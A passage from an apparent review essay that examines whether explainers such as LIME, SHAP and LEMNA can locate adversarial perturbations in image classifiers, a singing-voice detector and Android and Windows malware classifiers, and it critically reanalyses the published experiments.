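On images, the standard explainers at least roughly matched Hoedt and colleagues' baseline of choosing the segments with the largest perturbation, and they slightly beat it on AlexNet and Inception v3. This result is weaker than it seems because PGD changes each pixel by the same amount at every step, so the size of a segment's perturbation probably depends mostly on its number of pixels. For rectangles of equal size, the baseline's choice may be close to arbitrary.

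### Finding a single altered segment

In a second experiment, Hoedt and colleagues repeated on images a test by Praher and colleagues. The test keeps only the one, three or five segments with the largest perturbation altered, and uses cases where these are still enough to change the label. The explainer then had to pick the same number of segments. A perfect score was possible because they cut the perturbation along the explainer's own segment boundaries. It was almost never possible in the test by Göpfert and colleagues, because LIME's segments didn't line up with the attacked regions.

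When only one segment had changed, each explainer missed it in most cases. The results were slightly better with SLIC segments than with rectangles. When three or five segments had changed, the explainers tended to find between one and three, and very rarely found all of them.

Random guessing would give similar partial success. Someone who picks five of 11 SLIC segments at random will find about 2.3 of the five altered ones on average, and with 16 rectangles about 1.6. The test with a single altered segment is more informative, because a random guess would be right only about 9% of the time with SLIC segments and 6% with rectangles. The explainers may well have done better than that, but the segment they ranked first was usually not the altered one.

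This is compatible with the more favourable conclusion of Göpfert and colleagues. Their measure gave credit for partial overlap and allowed up to 20 segments, so LIME could score well without ranking the attacked region first.

### Why the choice of segments matters

Part of LIME's fall from 40.9% to 15.1% is due to the size of the segments rather than their shape. Three of 11 SLIC segments make up about 27% of an image, while three of 16 rectangles make up 19%, so the SLIC test restored more of the perturbation. When Hoedt and colleagues compared the two at equal percentages of segments, LIME still did better with SLIC, but the gradient methods did better with rectangles. The gradient methods' apparent advantage with SLIC at three segments therefore seems to come from the larger area.

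LIME probably benefits from the shape of the segments as well, because it works by removing them. A rectangle often cuts an object in two, and if the model can recognise the object from either half, removing one half changes the output little. This is the OR case from the worked example, in which a component gets a smaller weight because another is sufficient on its own. Removing a segment that follows colour boundaries is more likely to remove the whole object.

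Segments that are too large cause a different problem. Suppose an altered patch adds 2 to the score for the wrong label, but the rest of its segment contributes −2.5. If the model is linear, LIME gives the whole segment a weight of −0.5, so the segment appears to count against the wrong label even though it contains the attack.

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, found a similar effect when the cause was small and already known. Many scanned documents in a standard dataset carry identification codes that reveal their class, and earlier studies had shown that classifiers rely on them. They ran LIME on 60 documents with two kinds of segments, SLIC and boxes drawn around each piece of text. With text boxes, the code ranked first in 15 documents. With SLIC, it ranked in the top five in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was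 about 39. The comparison favours text boxes somewhat, because it includes only documents in which they had succeeded. Still, most investigators would miss a code ranked 39th.

Smaller segments don't always help, because they give LIME more weights to estimate from the same number of altered images. Telnoff and colleagues repeated LIME with different random samples and measured how well the rankings agreed. The rank correlation was 0.93 for text boxes alone but fell to 0.62 when they also divided the background with a 30-by-10 grid. The average R², a measure of fidelity, was 0.56 for text boxes and 0.22 for SLIC.

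The choice of segments can matter more than the choice of explainer. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared more than 300 combinations of segments, sampling methods and explainers on 1,000 unattacked photographs. The score is how much longer the model keeps its prediction when the least important pixels are removed first than when the most important are. Switching from a grid to SLIC raised LIME's average score from 15.0% to 17.4%. On the same grid, LIME, SHAP and two other removal-based explainers differed by only 1.2 percentage points. The score measures how well an explanation describes the model, so these results don't show that SLIC is better for locating attacks.

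*Beyond Pixels* (2024) takes its segments from a large segmentation model, which can outline whole objects as well as their parts. These segments should help when an attack covers an object, but an attacker can alter any group of pixels, including one that doesn't follow an object's edges.

### Should an attack land where the explanation points?

Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) raise a more basic objection in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*. They reasoned that an adversarial example should mainly change the regions that a reliable explanation marks. They trained a network to find lung nodules in chest X-rays and explained its output on one image with LIME and with Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map by combining the feature maps of a late layer, each weighted by how strongly the class score responds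 to it. An attack on the same image changed pixels with no visible relation to the regions the two methods highlighted. Woods and colleagues concluded that the explanations didn't reliably show what drove the network's output, and they blamed linear approximations.

The evidence is thin, mainly one X-ray with no number given for the overlap. A larger problem with the reasoning is that its premise fails even when the model is exactly linear. Suppose the right label leads by a margin of a − 2b, where a and b are the brightness of two regions. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.15, the margin is 0.5. Measured from a blank image, region a contributes +0.8 and region b contributes −0.3, so an explainer correctly marks a as the only support for the label.

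The smallest perturbation, by Euclidean length, that removes the margin is proportional to the weights. It lowers a by 0.1 and raises b by 0.2, which brings the margin to 0.7 − 0.7 = 0. The attack changes b twice as much as a, and b accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 drop in the margin. Although the explanation is exact, most of the attack falls outside the region it marks, because support depends on what is already in the image and an attacker looks for places where a small change has a large effect.

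Woods and colleagues also explained the image before the attack. In the four-segment example of the flower and the wolf spider, the attacker altered a segment that contributed nothing to the original score, so a correct explanation of the original photograph would not have marked it. One might therefore expect the mismatch in the X-ray whether the explanation was good or bad.

A weaker version of their premise is true. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if keeping them fixed guarantees the label, however the other pixels change within some limit. Any attack within that limit must alter at least one pixel in every sufficient explanation, because otherwise the label could not change. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) proves this relationship between explanations and adversarial examples, and *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023)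 uses it to compute the smallest explanations. However, the attack's changes don't have to be concentrated in a sufficient explanation.

The 608 successful attacks by Göpfert and colleagues average 5.4 per photograph, each in a separate region. A sufficient explanation of the original label must include pixels from every region where an attack succeeded, which means more than five regions on average. A single highlighted patch can't explain the label in this strict sense. LIME and Grad-CAM don't guarantee that it does, though people may well read their maps that way.

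*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025) confines attacks to the segments an explainer ranks highest and measures how far a deepfake detector's accuracy falls. This is a fairer way to check whether explanations identify sensitive regions, because the attack can't change other segments. However, success in the top segments means little if attacks on other segments succeed just as often. Göpfert and colleagues succeeded in at least 54% of the regions they tried, which they had chosen for their size rather than their importance.

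### Using the attack itself as the explanation

Woods and colleagues proposed using adversarial perturbations as explanations. These perturbations look like noise on an ordinary network, so the team first trained the network to resist attacks. Changing its output on an X-ray then took a larger and more concentrated perturbation. On photographs, the changes became recognisable. When the team pushed a picture of a sandwich towards "donut", a wrinkle in the bun turned into a hole.

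*FAME* (2026) computes a perturbation that moves the network's output to a chosen target, then blurs the absolute change at each pixel into a heat map. Maps like these show which pixels could change the prediction, but not which pixels someone has already changed. The experiments of Mądry and colleagues also suggest that many very different perturbations would work equally well.

The linear case helps explain why training against attacks concentrates the sensitive pixels. FGSM shifts a linear model's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it penalises that sum, which tends to push many weights to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) extends this explanation to two-layer networks and shows that a deep image network trained this way also has sparser gradient maps than a normally trained one. How widely an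 attack spreads over an image therefore depends partly on how the model was trained, so the scattered noise in the X-ray may be due more to that network than to LIME.

### Newer vision models

Inception v3 and the other four classifiers are convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many current vision models are transformers, which divide the image into patches and can relate distant patches directly. Neither main experiment seems to have been repeated directly on transformers, but two recent studies are relevant to whether the results would hold.

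In *IAP*, Dutta and Zhang (2025) confined each attack to one patch. Grad-CAM's highest point lay outside the patch in 53.7% of cases on ResNet-50 and 81.3% on Swin-B, a transformer, though the patches were designed to be inconspicuous.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explainers on one convolutional network and seven transformers or hybrids, without using attacks. One test checked whether an explainer's highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box around the main object, which a random pixel would do about 60% of the time. Grad-CAM succeeded for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer whose form of attention takes less computation. LIME's results varied less, at 94% on ResNet-50 and 90% on EfficientViT-B2.

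The ranking of explainers changed a lot between networks. The rank correlation averaged 0.35 over all pairs of networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So the fact that LIME ranked first on older classifiers is weak evidence that it would rank first on a transformer, even though its scores held up fairly well.

LIME was also the least stable of the 11 explanation methods that Nishankar and colleagues could test on ResNet-50 when they changed the image slightly. If an investigator tries to find an attack by comparing LIME's explanations of the original and attacked images, some of the difference would probably have appeared after a harmless change of the same size.

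## A singing-voice detector attacked through its spectrogram

A spectrogram is a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and brightness shows how much energy each frequency has at each moment. Many audio classifiers take spectrograms as input, so LIME can remove segments from them as it does from photographs. But the results are harder to judge by eye, because most people can't tell from a spectrogram where someone is singing.

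Praher and colleagues tested LIME on a network that decides whether a short excerpt of music contains singing. The task is well defined and has only two answers. People could also fool the network's predecessor by drawing on the spectrogram, which was a useful weakness. A web page for Schlüter's *Learning to Pinpoint Singing Voice from Weakly Labeled Examples* invites visitors to try this on a network.

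### The detector and the attacks

The detector is a convolutional network. Its input is the spectrogram of an excerpt lasting about 1.6 seconds, with 115 time frames and 80 frequency bands. It outputs a score for singing in the central frame, and the label is "singing" if the score exceeds 0.51. Praher and colleagues trained the network on songs annotated with where the singing starts and stops. It mislabelled 11.5% of the test data, averaged over five training runs.

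They cut each spectrogram into 20 equal rectangles, five along the time axis and four along the frequency axis. For each explanation, LIME ran the detector on 8,192 copies of the spectrogram, with different combinations of rectangles replaced by the spectrogram's mean value. That is less than 1% of the 1,048,576 possible combinations, but a preliminary test suggested that it was enough for repeated runs to give consistent explanations.

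The attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + α · J(x + δ, t)

Here t is the wrong label, J is the loss for that label, α is a fixed weight, and ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. The attack also caps the change to each value, as PGD does, but PGD doesn't penalize the total size of the perturbation. One version of the attack altered the recording's waveform and the other altered the spectrogram directly. Praher and colleagues used both because LIME works only on the spectrogram, so waveform attacks might be harder for it to locate.

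The waveform attack changed the label of 60.5% of excerpts and the spectrogram attack only 28.4%. Praher and colleagues perturbed whole songs, but the target labels applied to short overlapping excerpts. In the notes to their code, they suggest that this lowered the success rates, because a change that helped the attack on one excerpt could hinder it on neighbouring ones. From the successful attacks on each of 16 test songs, they sampled ten that changed "no singing" to "singing" and ten that did the reverse, giving at most 320 attacked excerpts for each version of the attack.

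### Symbols drawn on the spectrogram

In their first experiment, Praher and colleagues made the cause of the changed label visible. They took one excerpt without singing from each test song and drew symbols on its spectrogram, adjusting them until the label changed to "singing". In the three examples they show, LIME's top three segments correctly mark the drawing and the fidelity is fairly high, but they don't say how often this happened.

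Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, introduced cutting spectrograms into blocks for LIME. They judged the explanations partly by listening to the highlighted blocks and partly by comparing them with gradient maps. Across 1,349 excerpts, LIME's top three blocks contained an average of 46.5% of the points that the gradient maps highlighted. Because the true cause of each prediction was unknown, nobody could tell which method was wrong when the two disagreed. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that audio studies still rely mainly on looking at the maps.

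Other experiments confirm that LIME can find causes people can hear. Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, spliced singing into three of the ten time segments of instrumental excerpts, then ran LIME on the 656 excerpts that a similar detector labelled correctly. With the excerpt's mean value as the filler, LIME's top three segments included at least two of the sung ones in 84% of excerpts and all three in 34%. Three segments chosen at random would do so in about 18% and 1% of excerpts, respectively. It may be unreasonable to expect LIME to find all three every time, since the detector judges only the central frame and some of the sung segments may have had little influence on its output.

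In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) added coughs to recordings of happy speech and trained an emotion classifier on them to create a false cue. They explained the classifier's outputs with a procedure like LIME's that used a random forest (a set of decision trees) instead of a weighted sum. The procedure ranked a segment containing the cough above one without it about 92% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

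A drawn symbol is also easier for LIME to find because it is much larger than an imperceptible perturbation. In an excerpt without singing, a segment usually adds little to the singing score until someone draws on it, so replacing that segment with filler has nearly the same effect as erasing the drawing. The spectrogram attack could change each value by at most 0.1, while the detector's inputs have a standard deviation of about 1 in each frequency band. If the cap applies to those inputs, replacing a segment changes its values roughly ten times as much as the attack did, a mismatch like the one for photographs.

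### Three segments of an imperceptible attack

The second experiment measured how often the label flipped for LIME's top three segments. Praher and colleagues chose three because earlier work had treated it as a reasonable number to show a user. The label flipped for 21% to 53% of excerpts, depending on the attack.

Three segments cover only 15% of the spectrogram, which may be too few, so they repeated the test with every number from 1 to 20. LIME needed almost all 20 segments to bring the label-flip rate close to 100%. They also tested all the segments with a positive weight, which are those that supported the wrong label according to LIME. For comparison, they took the same number of segments where the perturbation was largest. The table gives the label-flip rates in percent.

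| Attack | Change of label | LIME's top three | All segments with positive weights | Same number, largest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | "No singing" to "singing" | 53 | 86 | 99 |
| Spectrogram | "No singing" to "singing" | 41 | 91 | 98 |
| Waveform | "Singing" to "no singing" | 21 | 49 | 74 |
| Spectrogram | "Singing" to "no singing" | 32 | 44 | 55 |

Choosing segments by the size of the perturbation did better in all four cases, and also for nearly every fixed number of segments. This rule needs the original recording, so it can't replace LIME, but its success shows that a better set of the same size existed. In the last row, even the larger perturbations flipped only 55% of labels, so some of LIME's failures there may have been unavoidable. Praher and colleagues report no rate for randomly chosen segments, so it's hard to tell how much LIME's ranking contributed.

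Both rules did worse when the attack changed "singing" to "no singing", so part of the drop is unrelated to LIME. Perhaps hiding a voice requires more of the perturbation than imitating one, or LIME gave fewer segments positive weights. But LIME also fell further behind the other rule, from 13 points to 25 for the waveform attack and from 7 to 11 for the spectrogram attack.

A likely reason is that the voice is still there after the attack. A segment with singing can still count against the wrong label even though the attack has weakened it, like component 2 in the worked example, so LIME gives it a negative weight and leaves it out. The same change in score would make the weight positive for an instrumental segment whose weight starts near zero.

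The experiment supports the claim that LIME doesn't pick the segments through which the attack worked. Praher and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that LIME doesn't pick the inputs most relevant to the prediction. But a violin note, for example, may deserve a high rank if it already raised the singing score before the attack.

### When one segment carries the attack

The third experiment, which Hoedt and colleagues later repeated on images, kept the perturbation only in the one, three or five segments where it was largest. When one segment was altered, LIME ranked it first in fewer than half of the excerpts. When three or five were altered, LIME rarely found all of them and sometimes found none.

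Hoedt and colleagues report the number of excerpts behind such results: 52 in which one segment was enough, 146 for three segments and 215 for five. With only 52 excerpts, the margin of error on a recovery rate is as much as 14 percentage points. Their audio results cover only the spectrogram attack, with the same settings and top-three rates (41% and 32%) as the 2021 study. These results therefore repeat part of that study and shouldn't count as a replication.

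If the excerpts came from the same sample of at most 320, these counts imply that the three segments with the largest perturbation flipped at least 46% of labels. That is higher than LIME's rate in either direction, but not by a huge margin.

Finding the altered segment in somewhat under half of cases would still be far better than the 5% expected by chance, so LIME's ranking probably contains information about where the attack is. The ranking is a reasonable way to decide which segments to examine first, but an investigator who examined only the top one would miss the attack more than half the time.

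Different settings might have helped LIME, but the obvious ones don't look promising. Praher and colleagues also tried filling missing segments with zeros and with the minimum value, and the results were similar to those with the mean. The choice of filler can matter a lot in audio, though. When Mishra, Benetos and colleagues used the excerpt's minimum value instead of its mean, the share of perfect answers fell from 34% to 7%. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*, found that no filler they tried was neutral. When they replaced entire spectrograms with a filler based on each frequency's average level, one classifier's top label was "mains hum" for 857 of 1,100 clips.

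Replacing the linear surrogate with a random forest might help more. Bolaños and colleagues compared surrogates on five sets of recordings in which they knew when the relevant sound occurred. The random forest located it best in every set, which they took as a sign that linear models miss interactions between segments. Still, the linear surrogates did far better than chance and were nearly perfect at locating a spoken word. All these sounds were audible, so we can't tell from these results how much a random forest would help with an imperceptible attack.

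### Why a good fit doesn't confirm the diagnosis

The fourth experiment used the excerpts with one altered segment to test whether an investigator who doesn't know the right answer could use fidelity, or how well LIME's surrogate fits, to decide when to trust an explanation. R² was only slightly higher on average when LIME had picked the altered segment, and the ranges for correct and wrong explanations overlapped heavily. Any threshold low enough to accept most of the correct explanations would therefore accept many wrong ones too.

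This is a particular problem because fidelity was fairly high for the drawn symbols. Someone who tried LIME on a few obvious cases would see good fits alongside correct answers and might conclude that a good fit indicates a correct answer.

It doesn't, for several reasons. The most basic is the one in the worked example, where even an exact linear approximation pointed to the wrong component.

R² is also an average dominated by copies that lack around half the spectrogram. With LIME's default sampling, only about 11 of the 8,192 copies would lack three segments or fewer. Such an average can hide a poor fit near the point being explained, as Burger (2026) found in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. He fitted simple surrogates around 50 points near the decision boundary of a small network with two input features. A score much like R² averaged 0.74 over the whole sampled neighbourhood but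 only 0.26 close to the point itself. Only 4.3% of the samples were that close, so they had little effect on the overall score.

Two surrogates can also fit about equally well but rank different features first. In a test on census records, Burger shuffled the values of some or all features among the samples used to fit LIME's surrogate. The surrogate's average squared error on real records near the input stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, but the top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he drew a new sample without shuffling. The test used tabular data and involved no attack, so the percentages may not carry over to audio.

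Removing the top-ranked segments and measuring how far the score falls is a more direct check on the explanation, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation has found the right location either. Bolaños and colleagues tried this check on a network that had to count the kicks in sequences of drum hits. SHAP scored best on it but was the worst at locating the kicks.

### Why LIME trails the size rule on audio but not on images

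On images, Hoedt and colleagues found that LIME did at least as well as choosing the largest perturbation. They recommended comparing several explainers because performance depends on the domain. But the image and audio experiments also used different attacks, segments and numbers of classes, so the difference in results may have little to do with sound.

The attack is probably the most important difference. The audio attack penalises the size of the perturbation, so it has a reason to make large changes only where they help. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss for the wrong label with respect to value i. The penalty and the loss balance when

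δᵢ = −(α/2) · gᵢ

To first order, this change lowers the loss by −gᵢδᵢ = (2/α) · δᵢ². The total over a segment is proportional to the sum of squared changes in that segment, which is the sum the size rule uses to rank segments. So for an attack on the spectrogram that has reached this balance, the rule ranks segments by how much they contributed to the error, as estimated by a linear approximation.

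In practice the match is looser, because some values reach the cap before the two terms balance and the attack may stop early. Praher and colleagues also perturbed whole songs, so part of the perturbation in one excerpt may contribute to the attack on neighbouring excerpts. Even so, the size of the audio perturbation should be a good indication of where it matters. On images, it is much less informative because of PGD's equal steps. LIME may therefore look worse on audio largely because perturbation size is a stronger competitor there.

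This can't be the whole explanation. The derivation doesn't apply directly to the waveform attack, because that attack penalises changes to the waveform, while the rule measures changes to the spectrogram. Yet the rule's lead over LIME was larger for the waveform attack in both directions.

The image comparison with the size rule also used SLIC segments, whereas the audio segments were rectangles. Rectangles also lowered LIME's scores on images, and they may suit sound even less well. Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020), in *audioLIME*, point out that sounds overlap on a spectrogram without hiding one another, and that the parts of a single sound may not be adjacent. For example, a sung note has energy at several multiples of its pitch, so a horizontal cut can put parts of the same note in different segments, which causes the same problem as splitting an object in an image.

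They solved this by having LIME remove whole sources, such as the vocals or the drums, instead of rectangles. This makes explanations easier to listen to, and it may help when the cause is a real instrument. It would probably help less with an imperceptible attack, because the program that separates the sources was trained to separate instruments, not to isolate a perturbation.

The gap may also be narrower on images because there are more classes. A partial perturbation of an image succeeds if it produces any of 999 other labels, while the singing detector has only one other label. Even a poorly chosen part of the perturbation therefore has more ways to succeed on images, so the choice of segments matters less.

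LIME used 8,192 altered copies per explanation on audio and only 512 on images, so the number of copies can't explain the contrast. A direct test would be to attack the singing detector with PGD and keep the same 20 rectangles. If LIME then did as well as the size rule, the penalty in the original attack would be the main reason LIME had done worse.

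## Malware classifiers and the features an attacker changed

Many malware detectors represent a program as a list of features that are either present or absent, and attackers mostly evade them by adding features. Removing an added feature restores its original value exactly, whereas removing a segment from a photograph or spectrogram usually changes the input far more than the attack did. Removal-based explainers should therefore have a better chance of finding what the attacker changed in malware than in images or audio.

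### How a program becomes a list of features

Drebin detects Android malware without running the app. It collects strings from the compiled code and from the manifest, a file that declares the app's parts and the permissions it requests. Each string is a feature, such as the permission to send text messages or the address of a website. The feature's value is 1 if the app contains the string and 0 if it doesn't. Drebin has more than a million features, but each app contains few of them. A linear model computes a malware score, w · x + b, and labels the app as malware if the score is at least zero.

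Malware detectors vary in the features they use. EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, describes each program with 2,351 features, including how often each byte value occurs and which functions the program imports. A detector can also run a program in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and record which system functions it calls and which libraries it loads.

In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) explain why attackers prefer to add features. Deleting part of a malicious app can easily break it, but requesting an unused permission or adding code that never runs leaves its behaviour unchanged. The attacker is therefore limited mainly by the number of changes rather than their size.

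A wrongly highlighted feature does more harm in malware classification than a wrongly highlighted pixel does in an image. Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, note that a heat map of an orange is still useful if it's inaccurate around the edges, but marking one wrong byte of machine code can lead an analyst to misread the code. People can also dismiss a stray pixel because its neighbours aren't marked, but neighbouring entries in a list of permissions and web addresses may be unrelated, so an analyst has to investigate each highlighted entry separately.

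### Multiplying the gradient by the input

Melis, Maiorca and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection*, adapted gradient attribution to such lists. The plain gradient gives high scores to many features that the app doesn't contain, which makes the explanation hard to read. They multiplied each gradient entry by the feature's value and rescaled the results so that their absolute values add up to 1. With m(x) as the malware score,

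rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ / Σⱼ |xⱼ · ∂m/∂xⱼ|

Absent features now get a score of zero. For a linear detector, the numerator is wᵢxᵢ, which is the feature's contribution relative to a blank input. An added feature goes from 0 to 1, so its contribution is wᵢ relative to either a blank input or the original app.

One example is a malicious app from the SmsWatcher family, which a linear model detected. The permission to send text messages had the largest attribution, at 10.9% of the total. Three of the app's own components followed at 9.7% each. They occur in only 0.04% of malware but work as a signature for the family. The strongest support for the label "benign", at 6.3%, came from a setting that starts a component when the user opens the app. About 96% of benign apps and 94% of malicious ones have this setting. If an attacker got this app past the detector by adding several features with smaller weights,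 the setting would still rank first among the features supporting "benign", even though the attacker didn't change it.

A random forest missed the same app. The forest's score changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Melis and colleagues trained a smooth model to imitate its labels and took the gradient from that model. The two models gave the same label to more than 99% of test apps. But about 96% of the apps were benign, so a model that labeled every app benign would probably have matched the forest nearly as often. Matching labels also don't guarantee similar gradients.

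The attributions in all the detectors were concentrated on a few features, which suggested that changing a few features would be enough to evade them. The 2020 study tested this idea on five kinds of classifier and two datasets. Detectors with more even attributions tended to be more robust when the attributions were computed with gradient times input or integrated gradients, but the evenness of plain gradient attributions did not reliably indicate robustness.

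Robust malware detectors spread their weights out, whereas training against attacks made gradient maps sparser on images. The difference comes from the limit on the attacker. An attacker who can add only k features can shift a linear score by the sum of the k weights that help the attack most, so the defender needs to avoid large individual weights rather than keep their total small.

### LEMNA: several linear models instead of one

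Guo and colleagues wanted to drop two of LIME's assumptions: that the model is roughly linear near the input, and that features act independently. LEMNA removes random features and records the model's outputs, as LIME does, but fits a weighted mixture of K linear regressions:

y = Σₖ πₖ (βₖ · x + εₖ)

subject to Σⱼ |βₖⱼ − βₖ,ⱼ₋₁| ≤ S for every k

Here πₖ is the weight of the k-th regression, βₖ is its list of coefficients and εₖ is random noise. Fitting alternates between assigning the altered copies to regressions and refitting each regression to its copies. LEMNA then selects the regression that best approximates the decision boundary near the input and ranks the features by its coefficients.

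The mixture handles nonlinearity because other regressions can fit the copies that behave differently, so those copies no longer distort the explanation, which is still a single weighted sum. The constraint, known as a fused lasso, handles dependence between features by forcing neighbouring ones to have similar coefficients. In a product review, for example, LEMNA can mark the phrase "not worth the price" instead of just "not".

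A closer fit doesn't always give a better diagnosis. In the earlier OR attack, either of two components was enough to cause the error. Two regressions with intercepts can fit that attack exactly if one of them covers the three inputs that contain at least one component. The output is the same for all three inputs, so both coefficients in that regression are zero and the explanation identifies neither cause. Another split fits equally well but identifies only one component as a cause.

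The fused lasso also makes sense only if the order of the features means something. Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA on a network that finds where functions begin in machine code, where order matters, and on a detector of malicious PDF files with 135 features. They set the fused lasso's limit, S, to 0.0001 for the code and 10,000 for the PDFs. A limit of 10,000 is so loose that it should have no effect on a model that outputs a probability, so LEMNA was effectively a mixture of regressions on the malware task. With six regressions, it had up to 810 coefficients to estimate from 500 altered copies.

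LEMNA's root-mean-square error on the PDF detector was 0.026, compared with 0.118 for LIME. On machine code, LEMNA's error was 0.010 to 0.020, compared with 0.153 to 0.178 for LIME. However, Guo and colleagues appear to have measured this error only at the inputs they were explaining, with one prediction per input. SHAP's surrogate has to match the model at those inputs, so SHAP would get a perfect score whatever its attributions were.

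In their other tests, Guo and colleagues changed the features that each explainer ranked highest. When they removed LEMNA's top five from a machine-code sequence, the label stayed the same in at most 25% of cases. When they copied the top five from one PDF into a PDF of the opposite class, the second file's label changed in 75% of cases. LIME did no better than random selection on the PDFs, which they attributed to the sparse feature lists. These results are stronger evidence that LEMNA finds features the model relies on, but the tests involved no attack.

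### An independent comparison reverses the ranking

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the PDF detector and compared LEMNA with other explainers on it and three other systems, including a neural network that uses Drebin's features. They removed the top-ranked features one at a time and measured how quickly the score for the predicted label fell. They also ran each explainer several times on the same input and measured what share of the top ten features the runs had in common.

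| Explainer | Remaining score, Android | Remaining score, PDF | Shared top ten, Android | Shared top ten, PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 1 | 1 |

A lower remaining score is better, and both LIME and integrated gradients scored lower than LEMNA on all four systems. Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own versions of LIME and LEMNA and used three regressions instead of Guo and colleagues' six, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the result. LEMNA's advantage over LIME therefore seems to depend on the implementation or settings.

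LIME's instability is a bigger concern for diagnosis. Two runs on the same app typically shared fewer than half of their top ten features, so an analyst could suspect different features after each run.

Warnecke and colleagues also found that removal-based explainers work poorly when the verdict is "benign". A few features make an app malicious, while many make it look harmless, so a benign app usually stays benign when random features are removed. Only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their altered copies labeled "malware". Below that share, the labels may vary too little to fit a useful surrogate. A successful evasion also produces the verdict "benign". The attacked app still contains malicious features, but a copy that lacks half of the app's features will usually lack about half of the malicious ones too.

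### Comparing the attacker's changes with the explanation

For eight classifiers, Amich and Eshete compared an attacker's changes to an input with the attributions for the attacked input. Five of the classifiers used 1,549 features, each recorded as present or absent while a Windows program ran in a sandbox. Two used EMBER's features, and one recognised handwritten digits.

The attacker knew which features the classifiers used but not how the classifiers worked. For malware, the attack added or increased features step by step until the label changed to "benign". For digits, it added random noise to the background. Amich and Eshete explained the malware classifiers with LIME and the digit classifier with SHAP, so their results can't separate the effect of the explainer from that of the task.

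They sorted the changes by each feature's attribution on the attacked input:

- A positive change has an attribution that favours a wrong label.
- A negative change has an attribution that favours the true label.
- A neutral change has an attribution of zero.

If n is the number of changed features and k the number of classes, the precision of an attack on one input is

½ · [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ pos(y)/n + neg(true)/n ]

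where the sum runs over the wrong labels y, pos(y) counts the changed features that favour y, and neg(true) counts those that oppose the true label. With two classes, this is simply the share of positive changes. With ten digits, it averages over all nine wrong labels, so a pixel that strongly favours "8" but opposes the other wrong digits lowers the precision, even if "8" is the label the model outputs.

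Amich and Eshete call an input highly correlated with its perturbation if the precision is above 0.5. Neutral changes lower the precision as much as negative ones do. If an attack makes four positive, three negative and three neutral changes, its precision is 0.4, so the input counts as weakly correlated even though more changes helped the attack than hurt it.

The table gives their results in percent. In the guided attack, they explained each input before attacking it and changed only features whose attributions favoured the true label.

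| Classifier | Accuracy after attack | Weakly correlated inputs | Negative changes | Accuracy after guided attack | Weakly correlated, guided | Negative changes, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, neural network | 6.1 | 65.4 | 33.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 14.2 |
| Sandbox, logistic regression | 21.8 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 0 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Sandbox, random forest | 18.6 | 63.9 | 60.7 | 0 | 51.5 | 51.3 |
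| Sandbox, decision tree | 7.8 | 33.2 | 37.9 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Sandbox, extra trees | 16.3 | 66.6 | 54.6 | 0 | 51.9 | 1.2 |
| EMBER, boosted trees | 56.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 27.2 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| EMBER, neural network | 12.1 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.7 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 33.1 | 55.7 | 49.4 | 24.7 | 35.5 | 43.4 |

On average, 45% of the attacked inputs were weakly correlated with their perturbations, but the share varied widely between classifiers. It was about two-thirds for four of the five sandbox classifiers and 5% or less for the EMBER classifiers. The earlier average of 36% for negative changes also combines widely different results.

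### Did the attacker waste a third of the changes?

Amich and Eshete concluded that a high evasion rate can make an attack look better than it is, because many of the changes work against it. This is plausible when the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals, since some of the added features are bound to be useless or counterproductive. The guided attack supports their conclusion. It lowered accuracy by a further 13 percentage points on average and the share of counterproductive changes by 20, so the explanations must contain information about which changes help.

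They also took the random forest's high share of negative changes as a sign of robustness to individual changes. The accuracy figures don't support this as a general rule. The forest's accuracy fell from 96% to 18.6%, while the boosted trees held up best, at 56.1%, despite having one of the lowest shares of negative changes.

Mistakes by the explainer would also produce negative changes. On audio, LIME missed the only altered segment more than half the time, so explainer error deserves as much attention as a wasteful attack does. Amich and Eshete blame the limits of LIME and SHAP for the negative changes that remained in the guided attack. In a longer version of the paper, they add that LIME's linear surrogate may suit random forests and extra trees poorly. Those two classifiers had the highest shares of negative changes.

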